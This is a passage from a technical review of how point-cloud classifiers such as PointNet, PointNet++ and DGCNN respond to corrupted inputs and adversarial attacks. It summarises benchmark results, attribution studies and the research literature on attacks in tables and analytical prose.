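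PointNet is also the least sensitive to all three kinds of local structure, on both ModelNet10 and ShapeNet objects. Shen and colleagues see this as a failure to encode local structure, because PointNet processes each point separately. But a classifier that is insensitive to small changes in the surface will also be insensitive to small damage. The same result could therefore count as robustness, though the classifier would miss fine detail that some tasks need. Adversarial training, however, made GCNN more sensitive to local structure and less sensitive to rotation.

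Shen and colleagues also asked whether the networks use large-scale structure. They measured how much two regions together add to the score beyond what each adds separately, with m other regions present. If the score is 0 without either region, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both, the interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. Strong interactions when many other regions are present would suggest that the network uses the arrangement of the whole object. In all the ordinarily trained networks, interactions were strongest with very few other regions present. The networks seemed to rely mainly on small combinations of parts, although they all pool over the entire object.

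This last result is less certain than the others because Shen and colleagues removed regions by moving their points to the centre. When only a few regions remain, most of the points are in a single dense spot. No network was trained on such an input, and PointNet may classify it as a guitar. The GCNN with adversarial training had a similar bias, classifying an empty input as a knife with high confidence.

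### Saliency maps for segmentation

Attribution is harder for segmentation, where every point has its own label and could have its own saliency map. Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Integrated Gradients-Based Saliency Maps*, combined these into one map per class for RandLA-Net on a street scan of Paris. They used *integrated gradients*, which changes a baseline input into the real one in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. They took the gradients of each class's probability, averaged over all the points in a sphere with a six-metre radius.

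They first checked that the maps depend on what the network has learned by comparing them with maps from a network with random weights and from one trained on shuffled labels. If the maps had matched, they would not have been evidence of what the trained network had learned. The maps passed both tests, with rank correlations between the original and new maps from −0.24 to 0.19.

The next test was to delete the points with the highest integrated gradients scores. Deleting the points with the largest absolute scores lowered the probability of the class, as it should. But the probability often rose when the ranking kept the signs, so that the deleted points were the ones that supposedly supported the class most. Integrated gradients can therefore find influential points, but the sign of a score doesn't reliably show whether a point supports or opposes a label. The results also depended on the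 baseline, and a baseline of all zeros worked best.

Many of the influential points for vegetation lay on the road surface. RandLA-Net may have learned to use the road as context or picked up an accidental pattern in the training data. The cut-off used to draw the map may also have exaggerated the effect. Maps of this kind can't show how much a global feature contributes, because averaging over all the labels mixes each point's influence on its own label with its influence on other points' labels. RandLA-Net also has no global vector.

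### The geometric shortcut

Networks with a wide receptive field can still produce features that represent very little. In *Sonata*, Wu, DeTone and colleagues (2025) studied self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving matching features to the same place in two altered copies of a scene. They found that earlier ones often took a *geometric shortcut*, matching points by simple cues such as height or surface direction. For a point on the arm of a sofa, the most similar points were those facing the same way in one earlier network, those at the same height in another, and those on the arms of sofas in Sonata, the paper's own network.

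Wu and colleagues measured the difference with a *linear probe*, a single linear layer trained to predict the labels from the frozen network's features. On ScanNet the best earlier method reached 21.8% mIoU, and Sonata reached 72.5%. The shortcut is hard to block because 3D networks use the coordinates in every operation. A point's colour can be hidden, but the network needs its position to find its neighbours. The most effective remedy was to remove the decoder, which carries features back to single points, so that training used only features of coarser regions. This raised the probe's score from 20.7% to 60.4%.

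The probe measures only what a linear layer can extract from the features, so features with a low score can still be useful. A network pretrained with the earlier method reached 78.2% after training with labels. Labels also discourage the shortcut, so the finding doesn't apply directly to PointNet. But height helps distinguish floors, ceilings and table tops, so a segmentation network is likely to keep using it.

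*Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) tests lidar features with a probe that receives no coordinates, and repeats the test with random noise in place of the features. The probe scored close to chance on the noise, so it wasn't exploiting the layout of the points. But the test can't rule out that the features themselves encode height. Pictures of features are weaker evidence than such tests, including those by Zhang and colleagues that show Utonia's features separating the objects in a room.

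### Properties of the whole shape

A more direct test of a global feature is whether it captures something that cannot be determined from any small region. For *FILTR*, Martinez and Ovsjanikov (2026) built 29,517 synthetic objects, each with one to six separate pieces and a total of zero to ten doughnut-like holes. They trained several networks to count the pieces and holes from 1,024 points. They also probed networks pretrained on ShapeNet. Among these, Point-BERT, a transformer with an extra token for the whole cloud, did best.

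| Share of objects counted correctly | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | Point-BERT, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 53.2% | 75.7% | 80.8% | 57.2% |
| Holes | 20.4% | 51.0% | 43.5% | 25.9% |

Since the labels are evenly distributed, guessing would give about 17% accuracy for pieces and 9% for holes. PointNet did better than that, but not by much for holes, even though it was trained on this task. The networks with neighbourhood features did far better on these global properties, probably because finding out whether two parts connect requires following the surface from point to point.

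PointNet's global vector therefore draws on every point, but its content is much less global. Most of this evidence fits the occupancy reading, in which the vector gives a rough picture of where the object has points, and later layers can often determine the category from that picture. This may be enough for labelling parts, since telling a chair's leg from its back requires knowing roughly where the seat is but not how many holes the chair has.

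## Tests with random damage to the input

A network that relies on a rough record of where an object has points should still work when many of them are missing, and PointNet did in its first tests. Qi and colleagues tested a PointNet classifier without alignment matrices on ModelNet40 objects after deleting half of their points. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points when the original 1,024 points were a random sample of the surface, and by 2.4 percentage points when farthest point sampling had spread them out.

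VoxNet, an earlier network, divides space into a 32 × 32 × 32 grid and records which cells contain points. In a similar test, its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 46.0%, while PointNet's fell by 3.7 percentage points. The grid is fine relative to the number of points, so most occupied cells probably hold only one, and deleting half of the points empties nearly half of those cells. In PointNet, if the point that supplies a channel's maximum is deleted, a neighbouring point with almost the same value can replace it.

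PointNet also kept more than 80% accuracy when a fifth of the points were outliers scattered through the surrounding sphere, but only after training on objects with outliers. The training data for its classifier also included jitter, so its good result on noisy points was for a kind of damage it had been trained on.

PointNet++ handled missing points even better. With multi-scale grouping and random deletion of points during training, its accuracy fell by less than 1% when the number of points dropped from 1,024 to 256. The single-scale version failed on sparse objects after ordinary training, but training with random deletion largely fixed this, so much of the stability may come from the training. Qi and colleagues found the original PointNet fairly robust too, which they attribute to its "focus on global abstraction rather than fine details". This is plausible because a channel that detects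 whether a region contains any points still works if only one remains, whereas describing the curve of a small patch takes several.

### Seven kinds of damage

Designers who choose their own tests can choose damage that suits their network. Ren, Pan and Liu (2022), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions*, introduced a common test called ModelNet-C. It applies seven kinds of damage to the ModelNet40 test objects, each at five levels of severity, and its rules forbid training on the same kinds. For each kind,

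corruption error = network's total error over the five levels / DGCNN's total error.

After random dropping, for example, DGCNN gets 24.8% of objects wrong and PointNet 12.4%, so PointNet scores 0.5. A lower score is better. PCT, in the last column, is a transformer that applies attention across all the points.

| Damage | DGCNN's error | PointNet | PointNet++ | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching or shrinking along each axis | 9.4% | 1.266 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
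| Jitter | 31.6% | 0.642 | 1.177 | 0.870 |
| Random dropping of 25% to 75% of points | 24.8% | 0.500 | 0.641 | 0.528 |
| Dropping 100 to 500 points in clusters | 20.7% | 1.072 | 1.802 | 1.000 |
| Adding 10 to 50 scattered outliers | 29.5% | 2.980 | 0.614 | 0.780 |
| Adding 100 to 500 points in clusters | 27.5% | 1.593 | 0.993 | 1.385 |
| Rotation by up to 30 degrees about each axis | 21.5% | 1.902 | 1.405 | 1.042 |
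| Mean | | 1.422 | 1.072 | 0.925 |

PointNet has the worst mean of the ten architectures that Ren and colleagues tested, although it does the best of these four on jitter and random dropping. The jitter has a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05 on objects with a radius of 1. Neighbouring points are a few hundredths apart, so jitter can scramble a small patch of surface while hardly changing the object's outline. PointNet computes no features for such patches, and Shen and colleagues found it the least sensitive to local structure.

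Randomly dropping points affects DGCNN by changing which points it selects as neighbours. If three quarters of the points disappear, a point's 20 nearest neighbours cover about four times as much surface as before. PointNet++ uses neighbourhoods with a fixed radius, so their size does not change, and PointNet does not use neighbourhoods.

Scattered outliers make up at most 5% of the points but reduce PointNet's accuracy to 12.1%, averaged over the five levels. Adding ten times as many points in clusters close to the object leaves accuracy at 56.2%. The bounds for max pooling predict this pattern because they depend on the distance of the added points, not their number.

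Ren and colleagues attribute PointNet++'s success with outliers to the ball query. A stray point is unlikely to fall inside a small ball around a point on the object, whereas a nearest-neighbour search can still include it where points are sparse. This explains why outliers have little effect on the object's local features, but not why they have little effect on the global feature. Farthest point sampling tends to choose stray points as centres, and the classifier max-pools over all the centres. Perhaps a stray centre does little harm because its ball contains little else, so its feature vector has few large values. Pooling everything into one vector is therefore not enough to make a network fragile, since fragility also depends on how extreme a feature a single stray point can produce.

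Ren and colleagues attribute PointNet++'s weakness when clusters of points are dropped to the same fixed radius. Balls at the edge of a hole lose some of their points, whereas a nearest-neighbour search finds replacements. But random dropping also removes points from the balls, and PointNet++ does better than DGCNN in that test. Losing the points on one side of a ball may be more misleading than losing points evenly, because it makes the middle of a surface resemble an edge.

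### Do neighbourhood features make a network robust?

Ren and colleagues conclude that using local structure is a key to robustness, because PointNet, the only network in their comparison without any local operations, has the highest mean error. Scattered outliers raise that mean considerably. Over the other six kinds of damage, PointNet's mean error is 1.16 and PointNet++'s is 1.15.

The networks also differ in much more than their use of neighbourhoods. Some came from a common collection of trained models and others from their designers, and Ren and colleagues caution that they didn't control the design choices rigorously. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes a more even comparison. It gives six networks the same training and tests them on ModelNet40-C, which has fifteen kinds of damage at five levels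 each. Two of the six are new to this report: RSCNN computes its filter weights from the relative positions of points in a ball, and SimpleView turns the cloud into images from several directions. The last column below is the average over every kind of damage except background noise, which adds random points in the box around the object.

| Network | Average error, all fifteen | Error with background noise | Average error, other fourteen |
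|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 28.3% | 93.6% | 23.7% |
| PointNet++ | 23.6% | 18.6% | 23.9% |
| DGCNN | 25.9% | 53.1% | 23.9% |
| RSCNN | 26.2% | 18.3% | 26.8% |
| PCT | 25.5% | 57.9% | 23.1% |
| SimpleView | 27.2% | 46.8% | 25.8% |

Without the test that adds stray points, PointNet moves from last place to second, although the top four networks are within a percentage point of each other. Stray points occur in real scans, so this severe weakness matters, but PointNet is otherwise about as robust as networks with neighbourhood features. Its error averages 28.3% over the five kinds of damage that change the density of points, compared with 31.6% for PointNet++ and 37.4% for DGCNN. It does worse than both when the damage rotates, shears or bends the object.

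The ball query can't be the only reason PointNet++ does badly on ModelNet-C when clusters of neighbouring points are removed. Its error there was 37.3%, far above those of PointNet and DGCNN. But when Sun and colleagues removed clusters in ModelNet40-C, PointNet++ had the lowest error of the six networks, 10.7%, against 12.0% for PointNet and 15.4% for DGCNN. Both tests use a PointNet++ with ball queries, so the size of the holes or the details of training must also matter.

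Ren and colleagues tested their conclusions by building a network, RPC, from the choices that had done best: nearest neighbours, attention, and grouping points by how sharply their features vary. RPC had the lowest mean error of the ten architectures, 0.863. But after they trained several networks with WOLFMix, their method of deforming parts of objects and mixing pairs of objects, RPC's mean error was 0.601, slightly higher than plain DGCNN's 0.590.

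It didn't carry over to real scans either. *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports results on ScanObjectNN-C, which applies the same seven kinds of damage to scanned objects. RPC scored 1.326, practically the same as PointNet's 1.328, while PointNet++ scored 0.969. However, Ren and colleagues found that networks with low error on ModelNet-C tended to be more accurate on real scanned objects, whereas accuracy on clean ModelNet40 objects barely predicted this. The benchmark's overall ranking may therefore be more useful than any single design rule drawn from it.

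WOLFMix helped PointNet less than the others. With scattered outliers, it raised DGCNN's accuracy from 70.5% to 91.6%, but PointNet's rose from 12.1% to only 34.3%. PointNet had reached over 80% with far more outliers when Qi and colleagues included them in training. A network that max-pools over single points can thus learn to ignore outliers, but it seems to need examples of them in training.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from batch normalisation and has little to do with pooling or neighbourhoods. Many networks use batch normalisation to rescale each layer's values, using averages recorded during training. When Sun and colleagues recomputed these averages from the damaged objects without changing the learned weights, the average error fell from 23.6% to 16.9% for PointNet++ and from 28.3% to 25.9% for PointNet.

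### Missing sides are harder than missing points

Random deletion thins out every part of an object, whereas a real scanner misses whole sides. Sun and colleagues imitated a scanner by tracing rays from a viewpoint to the original CAD model and keeping only the surfaces that the rays hit. The six networks got 55.0% of these objects wrong on average, and 71.6% when the remaining points also lay in the horizontal lines typical of a lidar scan.

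PointNet did best on the lidar version, but its error was still 54.9%, compared with 81.0% for DGCNN. On ModelNet-C, its error was only 12.4% when up to three quarters of the points were dropped at random. The early tests with missing points therefore measured an easy case. If the left half of a chair is missing, no nearby point can supply the maxima that came from that half.

### Damage to segmented objects and scenes

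Qi and colleagues also tested part segmentation on incomplete objects. They simulated Kinect depth-camera scans of ShapeNet models from six random viewpoints, and PointNet's mIoU was 5.3 percentage points lower on these scans than on complete models. Training included partial scans, however, so the result doesn't show how well PointNet handles missing surfaces when trained only on complete models.

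*PointCloud-C* (Ren, Kong and colleagues, 2022) provides a test with unfamiliar damage. Its ShapeNet-C dataset applies the seven kinds of damage from ModelNet-C to the ShapeNet part dataset. The error measure is one minus the mIoU, again divided by the same value for DGCNN. The first row of the table is calculated from the clean scores on the PointCloud-C project page, and the other rows are from Wang, Xu and colleagues.

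| Damage | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Stretching or shrinking | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| Jitter | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Random dropping | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Dropped clusters | 1.13 | 1.98 |
| Scattered outliers | 1.39 | 0.89 |
| Added clusters | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Rotation | 1.44 | 0.95 |
| Mean of the seven | 1.18 | 1.11 |

PointNet again has the higher mean error, but mostly because it labels clean parts less accurately than PointNet++ does. A second measure on the project page counts only the increase in error over clean objects, relative to DGCNN's increase. On that measure PointNet scores 1.056 and PointNet++ 1.850, so PointNet loses less accuracy when the input is damaged. The poor result of PointNet++ comes mostly from dropped clusters of points.

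Outliers still hurt PointNet more than most other kinds of damage, though its score of 1.39 is far below the 2.98 for classification. The direct path may account for some of the difference, since each original point keeps its own features even if stray points corrupt the global vector. Networks for this dataset also usually receive the object's category as a separate input, which may help. But part of the difference is arithmetic, because DGCNN's error on clean objects is twice as large here as in classification, which leaves less room for a high ratio. The published ratios don't show how much of the difference is arithmetic and how much is robustness.

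Two networks from 2024 have much lower means on ShapeNet-C. PointGL, the efficient network of Li and colleagues, has a mean of 0.82, and the transformer of Wang, Xu and colleagues has 0.81. The transformer's training suppresses the parts of an object it relies on most, so that it learns to use others. Nearly all of the improvement in both networks comes from the test with added points, where they score 0.40 to 0.43. Both are about 10% worse than DGCNN on jitter.

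The gains on added points may not reflect robustness. On ModelNet-C, PointGL scores 0.24 for outliers and 0.26 for added clusters. These scores correspond to errors of about 7%, barely above its 6.6% on clean objects. Four other recent networks score between 0.25 and 0.33 on both. All five networks may have learned to ignore several hundred extra points, but their scores would be similar if the testing software kept only the first 1,024 points of each cloud and discarded the additions.

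Qi and colleagues tested PointNet++ on whole rooms using simulated scans of ScanNet scenes. They placed a virtual camera 1.5 metres above the centre of the floor, turned it in eight directions and kept only the points visible from it, which are dense near the camera and sparse far away. The single-scale version's accuracy fell sharply, while the version with multi-scale grouping and random deletion of points during training lost only a little and was the most accurate of the networks compared. The scene version of PointNet++ has no global vector, so a network can evidently withstand uneven density without one.

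*Robo3D* (2023) extends corruption tests to driving scenes. It finds that how a network represents the points, how its training data is altered and which training strategy is used can all severely affect performance on damaged input. It also proposes a training method that makes networks less sensitive to point density. Because so many factors affect the scores, comparing finished networks is a poor way to isolate the effect of a global feature.

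### Average damage and the worst case

A corruption benchmark gives little information about the worst damage of the same size, because there are about 10²¹⁸ ways to delete 200 points from a cloud of 1,024, and a benchmark includes only a few per object. If one deletion in a million led to a wrong label, a test on 2,468 objects at five levels would most likely contain no such deletion.

Random damage is a poor guide to the harm an attacker can do. Zheng and colleagues used saliency scores to choose which points to delete, and these deletions were far more harmful than random ones. Ren and colleagues left attacks out of ModelNet-C because the worst case is also a poor guide to ordinary damage.

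Training results also show that robustness to attacks differs from robustness to random damage. Adversarial training, which is designed to withstand an attacker, lowered PointNet's average error on ModelNet40-C from 28.3% to 25.9%, mostly by helping with noise and deformed shapes. Mixing random points from two training objects lowered it to 21.8%. DGCNN and PCT also gained more from mixing than from adversarial training.

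## Attacks on networks that label whole objects

In PointNet's classifier, the layers that compute the class scores receive only the global feature, so altering an object can change its label only if it changes that feature. PointNet++ and DGCNN also max-pool their features into one vector before they classify an object, although the features they pool describe neighbourhoods. Because local features have no direct path to the class scores, attacks on classifiers are the cleanest test of how easily an attacker can corrupt a global feature. However, a successful attack doesn't show which stage of the network is at fault. To identify that stage, researchers have to compare networks that pool different features, or change only the pooling.

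### The first attacks

*Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) introduced the first attacks designed specifically for point clouds. Using a version of the CW attack, Xiang, Qi and Li took 250 objects from ten ModelNet40 classes and tried to make PointNet label each one as each of the other nine classes. When the attack could move all 1,024 points, all 2,250 attempts succeeded. The average change had an L2 length of 0.30, which is less than 0.01 per point if spread evenly, on objects that fit in a ball of radius 1. Lorenz and colleagues could not certify any objects for an ordinarily trained max-pooling classifier when each coordinate could shift by 0.01. Their classifier received only 64 points, but Xiang's result suggests that certification failed at least partly because the network is that fragile.

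Attacks that added points also succeeded in every attempt. They copied the object's critical points and then moved the copies. On average, 51 or 88 points ended up more than 0.01 from the original object, depending on how the attack measured distance. An added point can't lower the maximum in any channel, as long as the alignment matrices stay the same. Raising some channels was therefore enough to make the network label a bottle as any of nine other classes, even though all of the bottle's original points were still in the data.

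Xiang and colleagues also restricted the added points to a few compact clusters, initially placed where objects of the target class tend to have critical points. One cluster of 32 points succeeded in 78.8% of attempts, two in 98.2% and three in 99.3%. A single cluster had to be larger, averaging 0.54 across, compared with 0.18 for each of three clusters. When the clusters were miniature aeroplanes instead of free shapes, the success rates were 54.6%, 93.8% and 97.3%. These results fit the idea that PointNet's global feature records which regions contain points, since filling a few regions typical of a vase makes the network label the object a vase. However, they are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose the clusters' starting positions.

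The altered objects fooled other networks much less often. Objects with slightly moved points fooled a second PointNet, trained from different initial weights, only 5.5% of the time. Objects with three added clusters fooled it 48.3% of the time, but PointNet++ only 8.9% of the time and DGCNN 16.9%. Moving points slightly apparently exploits details of one network's weights, while adding clusters exploits something that PointNets have in common.

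Xiang and colleagues nevertheless credited max pooling with part of PointNet's robustness, based on a test with handwritten digits. They attacked an image network, LeNet, and then converted the altered images into point clouds for PointNet. At one attack strength, LeNet's accuracy fell to 12.0% and PointNet's only to 94.1%. This result is weak evidence about max pooling, because the attack was computed from LeNet's gradients and only transferred to PointNet. The conversion also reduced every pixel to black or white, and this step alone raised LeNet's accuracy to 75.4%.

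Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, gave a more specific reason to think max pooling helps. A point that supplies no channel maximum has a gradient of zero, so an attack that follows gradients leaves it in place. If a defence then deletes the points the attack moved, the untouched points can represent the object in their place. Liu and colleagues added that points on a clean surface are fairly evenly spaced, which makes misplaced ones easy to find, and that deleting some points hardly changes the shape. They concluded that point networks are inherently more robust than image networks.

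The argument depends on the network having a defence. Without one, the hidden points don't help, because the attacker only has to move the visible ones. A ten-step gradient attack by Liu and colleagues fooled an undefended PointNet on 90.1% of the objects it had classified correctly. They didn't test an image network under the same conditions, so the comparison with images is inferred from how the data behave rather than measured.

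### Altering only a few points

If max pooling discards most points, changing a few of the others may be enough to fool the network. In *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020) looked for the fewest changes needed by penalising the number of altered points as well as the size of the change. Their attack fooled PointNet on 89.4% of ModelNet40 objects by moving an average of 36 of the 1,024 points, or about 4%. Adding 38 points instead fooled it on 89.0%.

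About half of the points that the attack moved were critical points, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of one. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack finds the points PointNet depends on. The overlap is hard to judge without knowing how much to expect by chance. If 400 of an object's 1,024 points were critical, about 39% of randomly chosen points would be critical.

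In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus (2021) moved only one point per object. They used integrated gradients to find the point that contributed most to the correct label, then moved it until the label changed. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of objects for PointNet, 99.1% for PointNet++ and 90.9% for DGCNN.

Those rates are similar for the three networks, but the point had to move very different distances. It ended up about 0.85 from the rest of the object for PointNet, 1.7 for DGCNN and 16 for PointNet++, when each coordinate of the original objects lies between −1 and 1. Simple software would discard a point 16 units away. The point probably affects PointNet++ through the last pooling stage, which uses the positions of the centres as well as their features. A stray point is almost certain to become a centre, and its extreme position can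 then produce an extreme value.

Attacking one point was usually enough to make a network misclassify an object, but seldom enough to make it assign a chosen class. Tan and Kotthaus's one-point attack succeeded on 58.5% of objects when the target was the class PointNet ranked second, 20.9% when it was a random class, and 6.3% when it was the least likely class. With an average of five to thirteen points, the success rate was above 97% for all three kinds of target.

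PointNet seems more vulnerable to a few points in new places than to the loss of a few points. If it based its decisions on a handful of points, deleting them should be as harmful as moving them, but it still classified 44.3% of objects correctly after Zheng and colleagues had deleted the 200 points with the highest saliency scores. Kim's attack was also about as successful when it added points as when it moved them, even though adding points leaves the original ones in place. The bounds for max pooling support the same conclusion, because a new point can be much farther from the object than a deleted point was from its neighbours.

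Tan and Kotthaus tested the role of the pooling step by training PointNet with four different ones and repeating the one-point attack.

| Pooling | Accuracy on clean objects | Success of the one-point attack | Concentration of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1% | 98.7% | 0.91 |
| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% | 0.53 |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% | 0.49 |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% | 0.57 |

The last column is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all points have equal influence on the answer and close to 1 if a few points have nearly all of it. Tan and Kotthaus suggest that a network is more robust when it spreads its decision over more points. They note that the median is an exception. It concentrates influence slightly more than the average does, yet is almost immune to attack, because moving one point among 1,024 can shift a middle value only as far as the next value.

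The large gap between max and average pooling agrees with theory, but the exact figures depend on more than the pooling. With 1,024 points in every object, a sum is 1,024 times the average, so the layers after pooling can compute the same functions from either. The difference between 44.8% and 16.7% must therefore come from how the two networks trained or how well the attack suited them. Tan and Kotthaus had tuned the attack's step size on the max-pooling version and kept it for the others, which could make the alternatives look more robust than they are. The attack could also move a point any distance, and when it succeeded against average pooling, it had moved the point about 3 units, over three times as far as for max pooling.

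Tan and Kotthaus also disagree with Liu and colleagues about images, concluding that point networks appear more fragile than image networks. A well-known attack on single pixels succeeded at most 71.66% of the time, less often than their attack did on the standard PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN when any wrong label counted as success. This comparison isn't fair either, because a pixel can only vary between black and full brightness, while a point can move any distance.

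### Why the rankings disagree

Kim and colleagues call PointNet the most fragile of the five networks they attacked and DGCNN the most robust. Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, also found DGCNN the least affected of four networks. The order of robustness is different under other attacks. The table shows the share of ModelNet40 objects on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | What it alters | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
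|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, one step | All points with a gradient | 58.8% | 36.5% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, ten steps | All points with a gradient | 90.1% | 96.4% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, ten large moves | At most ten points | 56.4% | 9.8% | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 36, 59 and 107 points on average | 89.4% | 88.8% | 62.2% |
| Tan and Kotthaus | One point, any distance | 98.7% | 99.1% | 90.9% |

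PointNet does worse than PointNet++ against a one-step attack and better against a ten-step attack. Both attacks used the same step size, and the ten-step attack ended with a smaller total change, so the budget doesn't explain this reversal. In a test on PointNet with 16 easily distinguished classes, the average L2 length of the change was 0.6 for ten steps and 1.0 for one. A gradient describes the network only near the current input. In PointNet++, a small movement can change which points fall into a ball, so the gradient at the start may poorly predict the effect of a long step. The ten-step attack avoids this problem by recomputing the gradient at each step.

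A weak attack can thus make a network seem safe. In *Defense-PointNet*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2020) used a single step of nominal size 0.1 to attack a PointNet that sorted ShapeNet objects into 16 categories. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 86.6%, which they describe as evidence that PointNet is hard to attack, but doubling the step lowered accuracy to 64.8%. They call the method FGSM, but their formula adds the gradient rather than its sign, so points with small gradients would hardly move and the step size of 0.1 isn't comparable with an FGSM budget of 0.1.

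The number of points that an attacker may alter also matters. PointNet++ resisted the ten large moves far better than PointNet did, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to its grouping of points into small balls, which exclude a point that has moved far away. This grouping offers no such protection when every point can move slightly. Many small movements also change the fine shape of the surface, which neighbourhood features record and PointNet largely ignores. That could be why PointNet++ was the weaker network under the ten-step attack, although none of these experiments isolates the cause.

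DGCNN may do well partly because the inputs that fool it are hard to find. Hamdi and colleagues suggest that because DGCNN keeps choosing new neighbours, the gradient can change direction sharply from one step to the next and misdirect the attack. If so, a better search should find those inputs. *Local Aggressive Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Cloud* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents such a search. The attack moves only a salient part of the object, aims for the most likely wrong class, and pulls unhelpful points back so that others can move further. It fooled DGCNN on 99.9% of objects, PointNet on 99.3% and PointNet++ on 98.9%.

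Part of the increase from 62.2% comes from altering more points. In a separate test, Sun, Chen and colleagues varied the share of each object's points that the attack could move. When it could move about a quarter of them, it succeeded on 95.5% of objects for PointNet and 95.2% for DGCNN. At about 40%, it succeeded on 96.8% and 98.5%, so DGCNN went from slightly more robust than PointNet to slightly less robust.

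Most of the differences between networks disappear when the attack budget is large. When Hamdi and colleagues let every coordinate change by up to 0.18, three attacks each fooled PointNet, two versions of PointNet++ and DGCNN on 94.8% to 100% of objects. The networks can't be ranked at a budget that large, or at one so small that every attack fails. DGCNN's advantage appeared only at budgets between these extremes.

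The order changes again when the attacker has no access to the target network. The AdvPC attack of Hamdi and colleagues is designed to transfer from one network to another. The altered object must fool the classifier both directly and after passing through an auto-encoder, a network that smooths out the changes by compressing the object and rebuilding it. At the same limit of 0.18, attacks built on the other three networks fooled PointNet on 15% of objects on average, DGCNN on 28%, and the two versions of PointNet++ on 31% and 49%. PointNet already gets 7% of unaltered objects wrong, so the attacks added little to its error rate.

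By this measure, PointNet is the most robust of the four. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the other three use neighbourhood features and probably share weaknesses that PointNet lacks. The two versions of PointNet++ are also closely related, so attacks transfer more easily between them. PointNet's weaknesses also transfer poorly to other networks. Tan and Kotthaus found that one-point attacks built on PointNet had little effect on PointNet++ and DGCNN.

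The most consistent finding about the global feature is that max pooling over single points makes a network easy to fool with a few points in new places. When an attacker can adjust hundreds of points, networks that pool neighbourhood features are about as vulnerable, and sometimes slightly more so.

### Preserving the surface, changing the topology

Most of these attacks limit how far points move, but this doesn't guarantee that the surface still looks natural. Others control the shape more directly. It would be useful if they showed whether a network depends on fine detail or overall form.

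Liu, Yu and Su tested an attack in which each point could slide only within the triangle of the CAD model from which it came, so the spacing of the points changed but the surface did not. The success rate of the ten-step attack fell from 90.1% to 26.0% for PointNet and from 96.4% to 24.5% for PointNet++. Part of the drop reflects smaller movements, but allowing larger ones raised success only to between 30% and 40%. With the 16 easily distinguished classes, success was below 5% for both networks. Most of the damage therefore required points to leave the surface, where they can produce values that no point of the original object would.

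Liu and Hu (2024), in *Explicitly Perceiving and Preserving the Local Geometric Structures for 3D Point Cloud Attack*, use a looser constraint. Their attack passes the object through filters at several scales, from coarse to fine, and keeps the filtered results close to those of the original. They report that it works well on various classifiers, is hard to notice and resists several defences. Such an attack shows that a network can fail while each small region keeps its structure. The network may still use small regions, since the slight changes that remain in them could contribute to the failure.

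In *Topo-ADV*, Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026) instead try to change a global property, the object's topology. Topology describes features of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as its number of separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. To measure it for a point cloud, one can grow a ball around each point and record the sizes at which pieces merge and loops or cavities appear and vanish. The attack makes this record differ from the original object's while keeping distances, surface directions and curvature similar. On ModelNet40, it fooled PointNet on 99.86% of objects and DGCNN on all of them.

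The topological part of Nampoothiry and colleagues' attack did not measurably help it fool PointNet. The attack succeeded 99.19% of the time with only the part designed to produce a wrong label, and 99.09% with the topological part added. The full attack, which also constrains the surface, succeeded 99.86% of the time. These results are evidence against the paper's conclusion that topology is an overlooked weakness of these networks.

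Their evidence that the topology changed is also weak. They count two clouds as different if a summary of the record differs at all, so ordinary jitter would count as a change. The summary changed mostly for cavities and very little for pieces and loops. Without the same measurement for an attack that disregards topology, we can't tell how much of the change the topological part caused.

PointNet is unlikely to depend on topology. It could barely count holes even when Martinez and Ovsjanikov trained it to, so it probably doesn't use holes to tell a chair from a table.

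Neither approach shows which scale the networks depend on. Nampoothiry and colleagues compared ten earlier attacks, some of which preserve curvature or the surface, and all ten fooled both networks on at least 96% of objects. These rates are too close to the maximum for a useful comparison. A better test would give two attacks the same small perturbation budget, restrict one to fine detail and the other to overall form, and compare their success rates.

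### Predicting vulnerable points from geometry

Vulnerable points might also be recognisable from the object alone, without a network. In *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022) computed fourteen features for each point. These include the point's distance from the centre of the object, the number of points nearby, and several measures of how much it differs from the average of its neighbours, a difference that is large at edges and corners. They fitted a weighted sum of these features to the saliency scores of the most salient points in PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN.

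Ten of the features had a statistically significant effect for PointNet, and eleven did for the other two networks. These features were nearly the same across the three networks and had similar weights. They included the distance from the centre, which describes a point's place in the whole object, and the measures of edges, which describe its surroundings. The saliency score itself contains the square of the distance from the centre, so this result doesn't show that distance matters to the networks. Several features also measure almost the same thing, so their individual weights can't be compared.

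Deleting the predicted points gives a more useful result. The table shows how often deleting 100 points led to a wrong label. Naderi and colleagues didn't use PointConv when fitting the prediction.

| Points deleted | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random points | 13.8% | 11.7% | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| 100 predicted from geometry | 21.8% | 17.5% | 22.1% | 18.1% |
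| 100 with the highest saliency scores | 40.0% | 19.7% | 25.5% | 22.0% |

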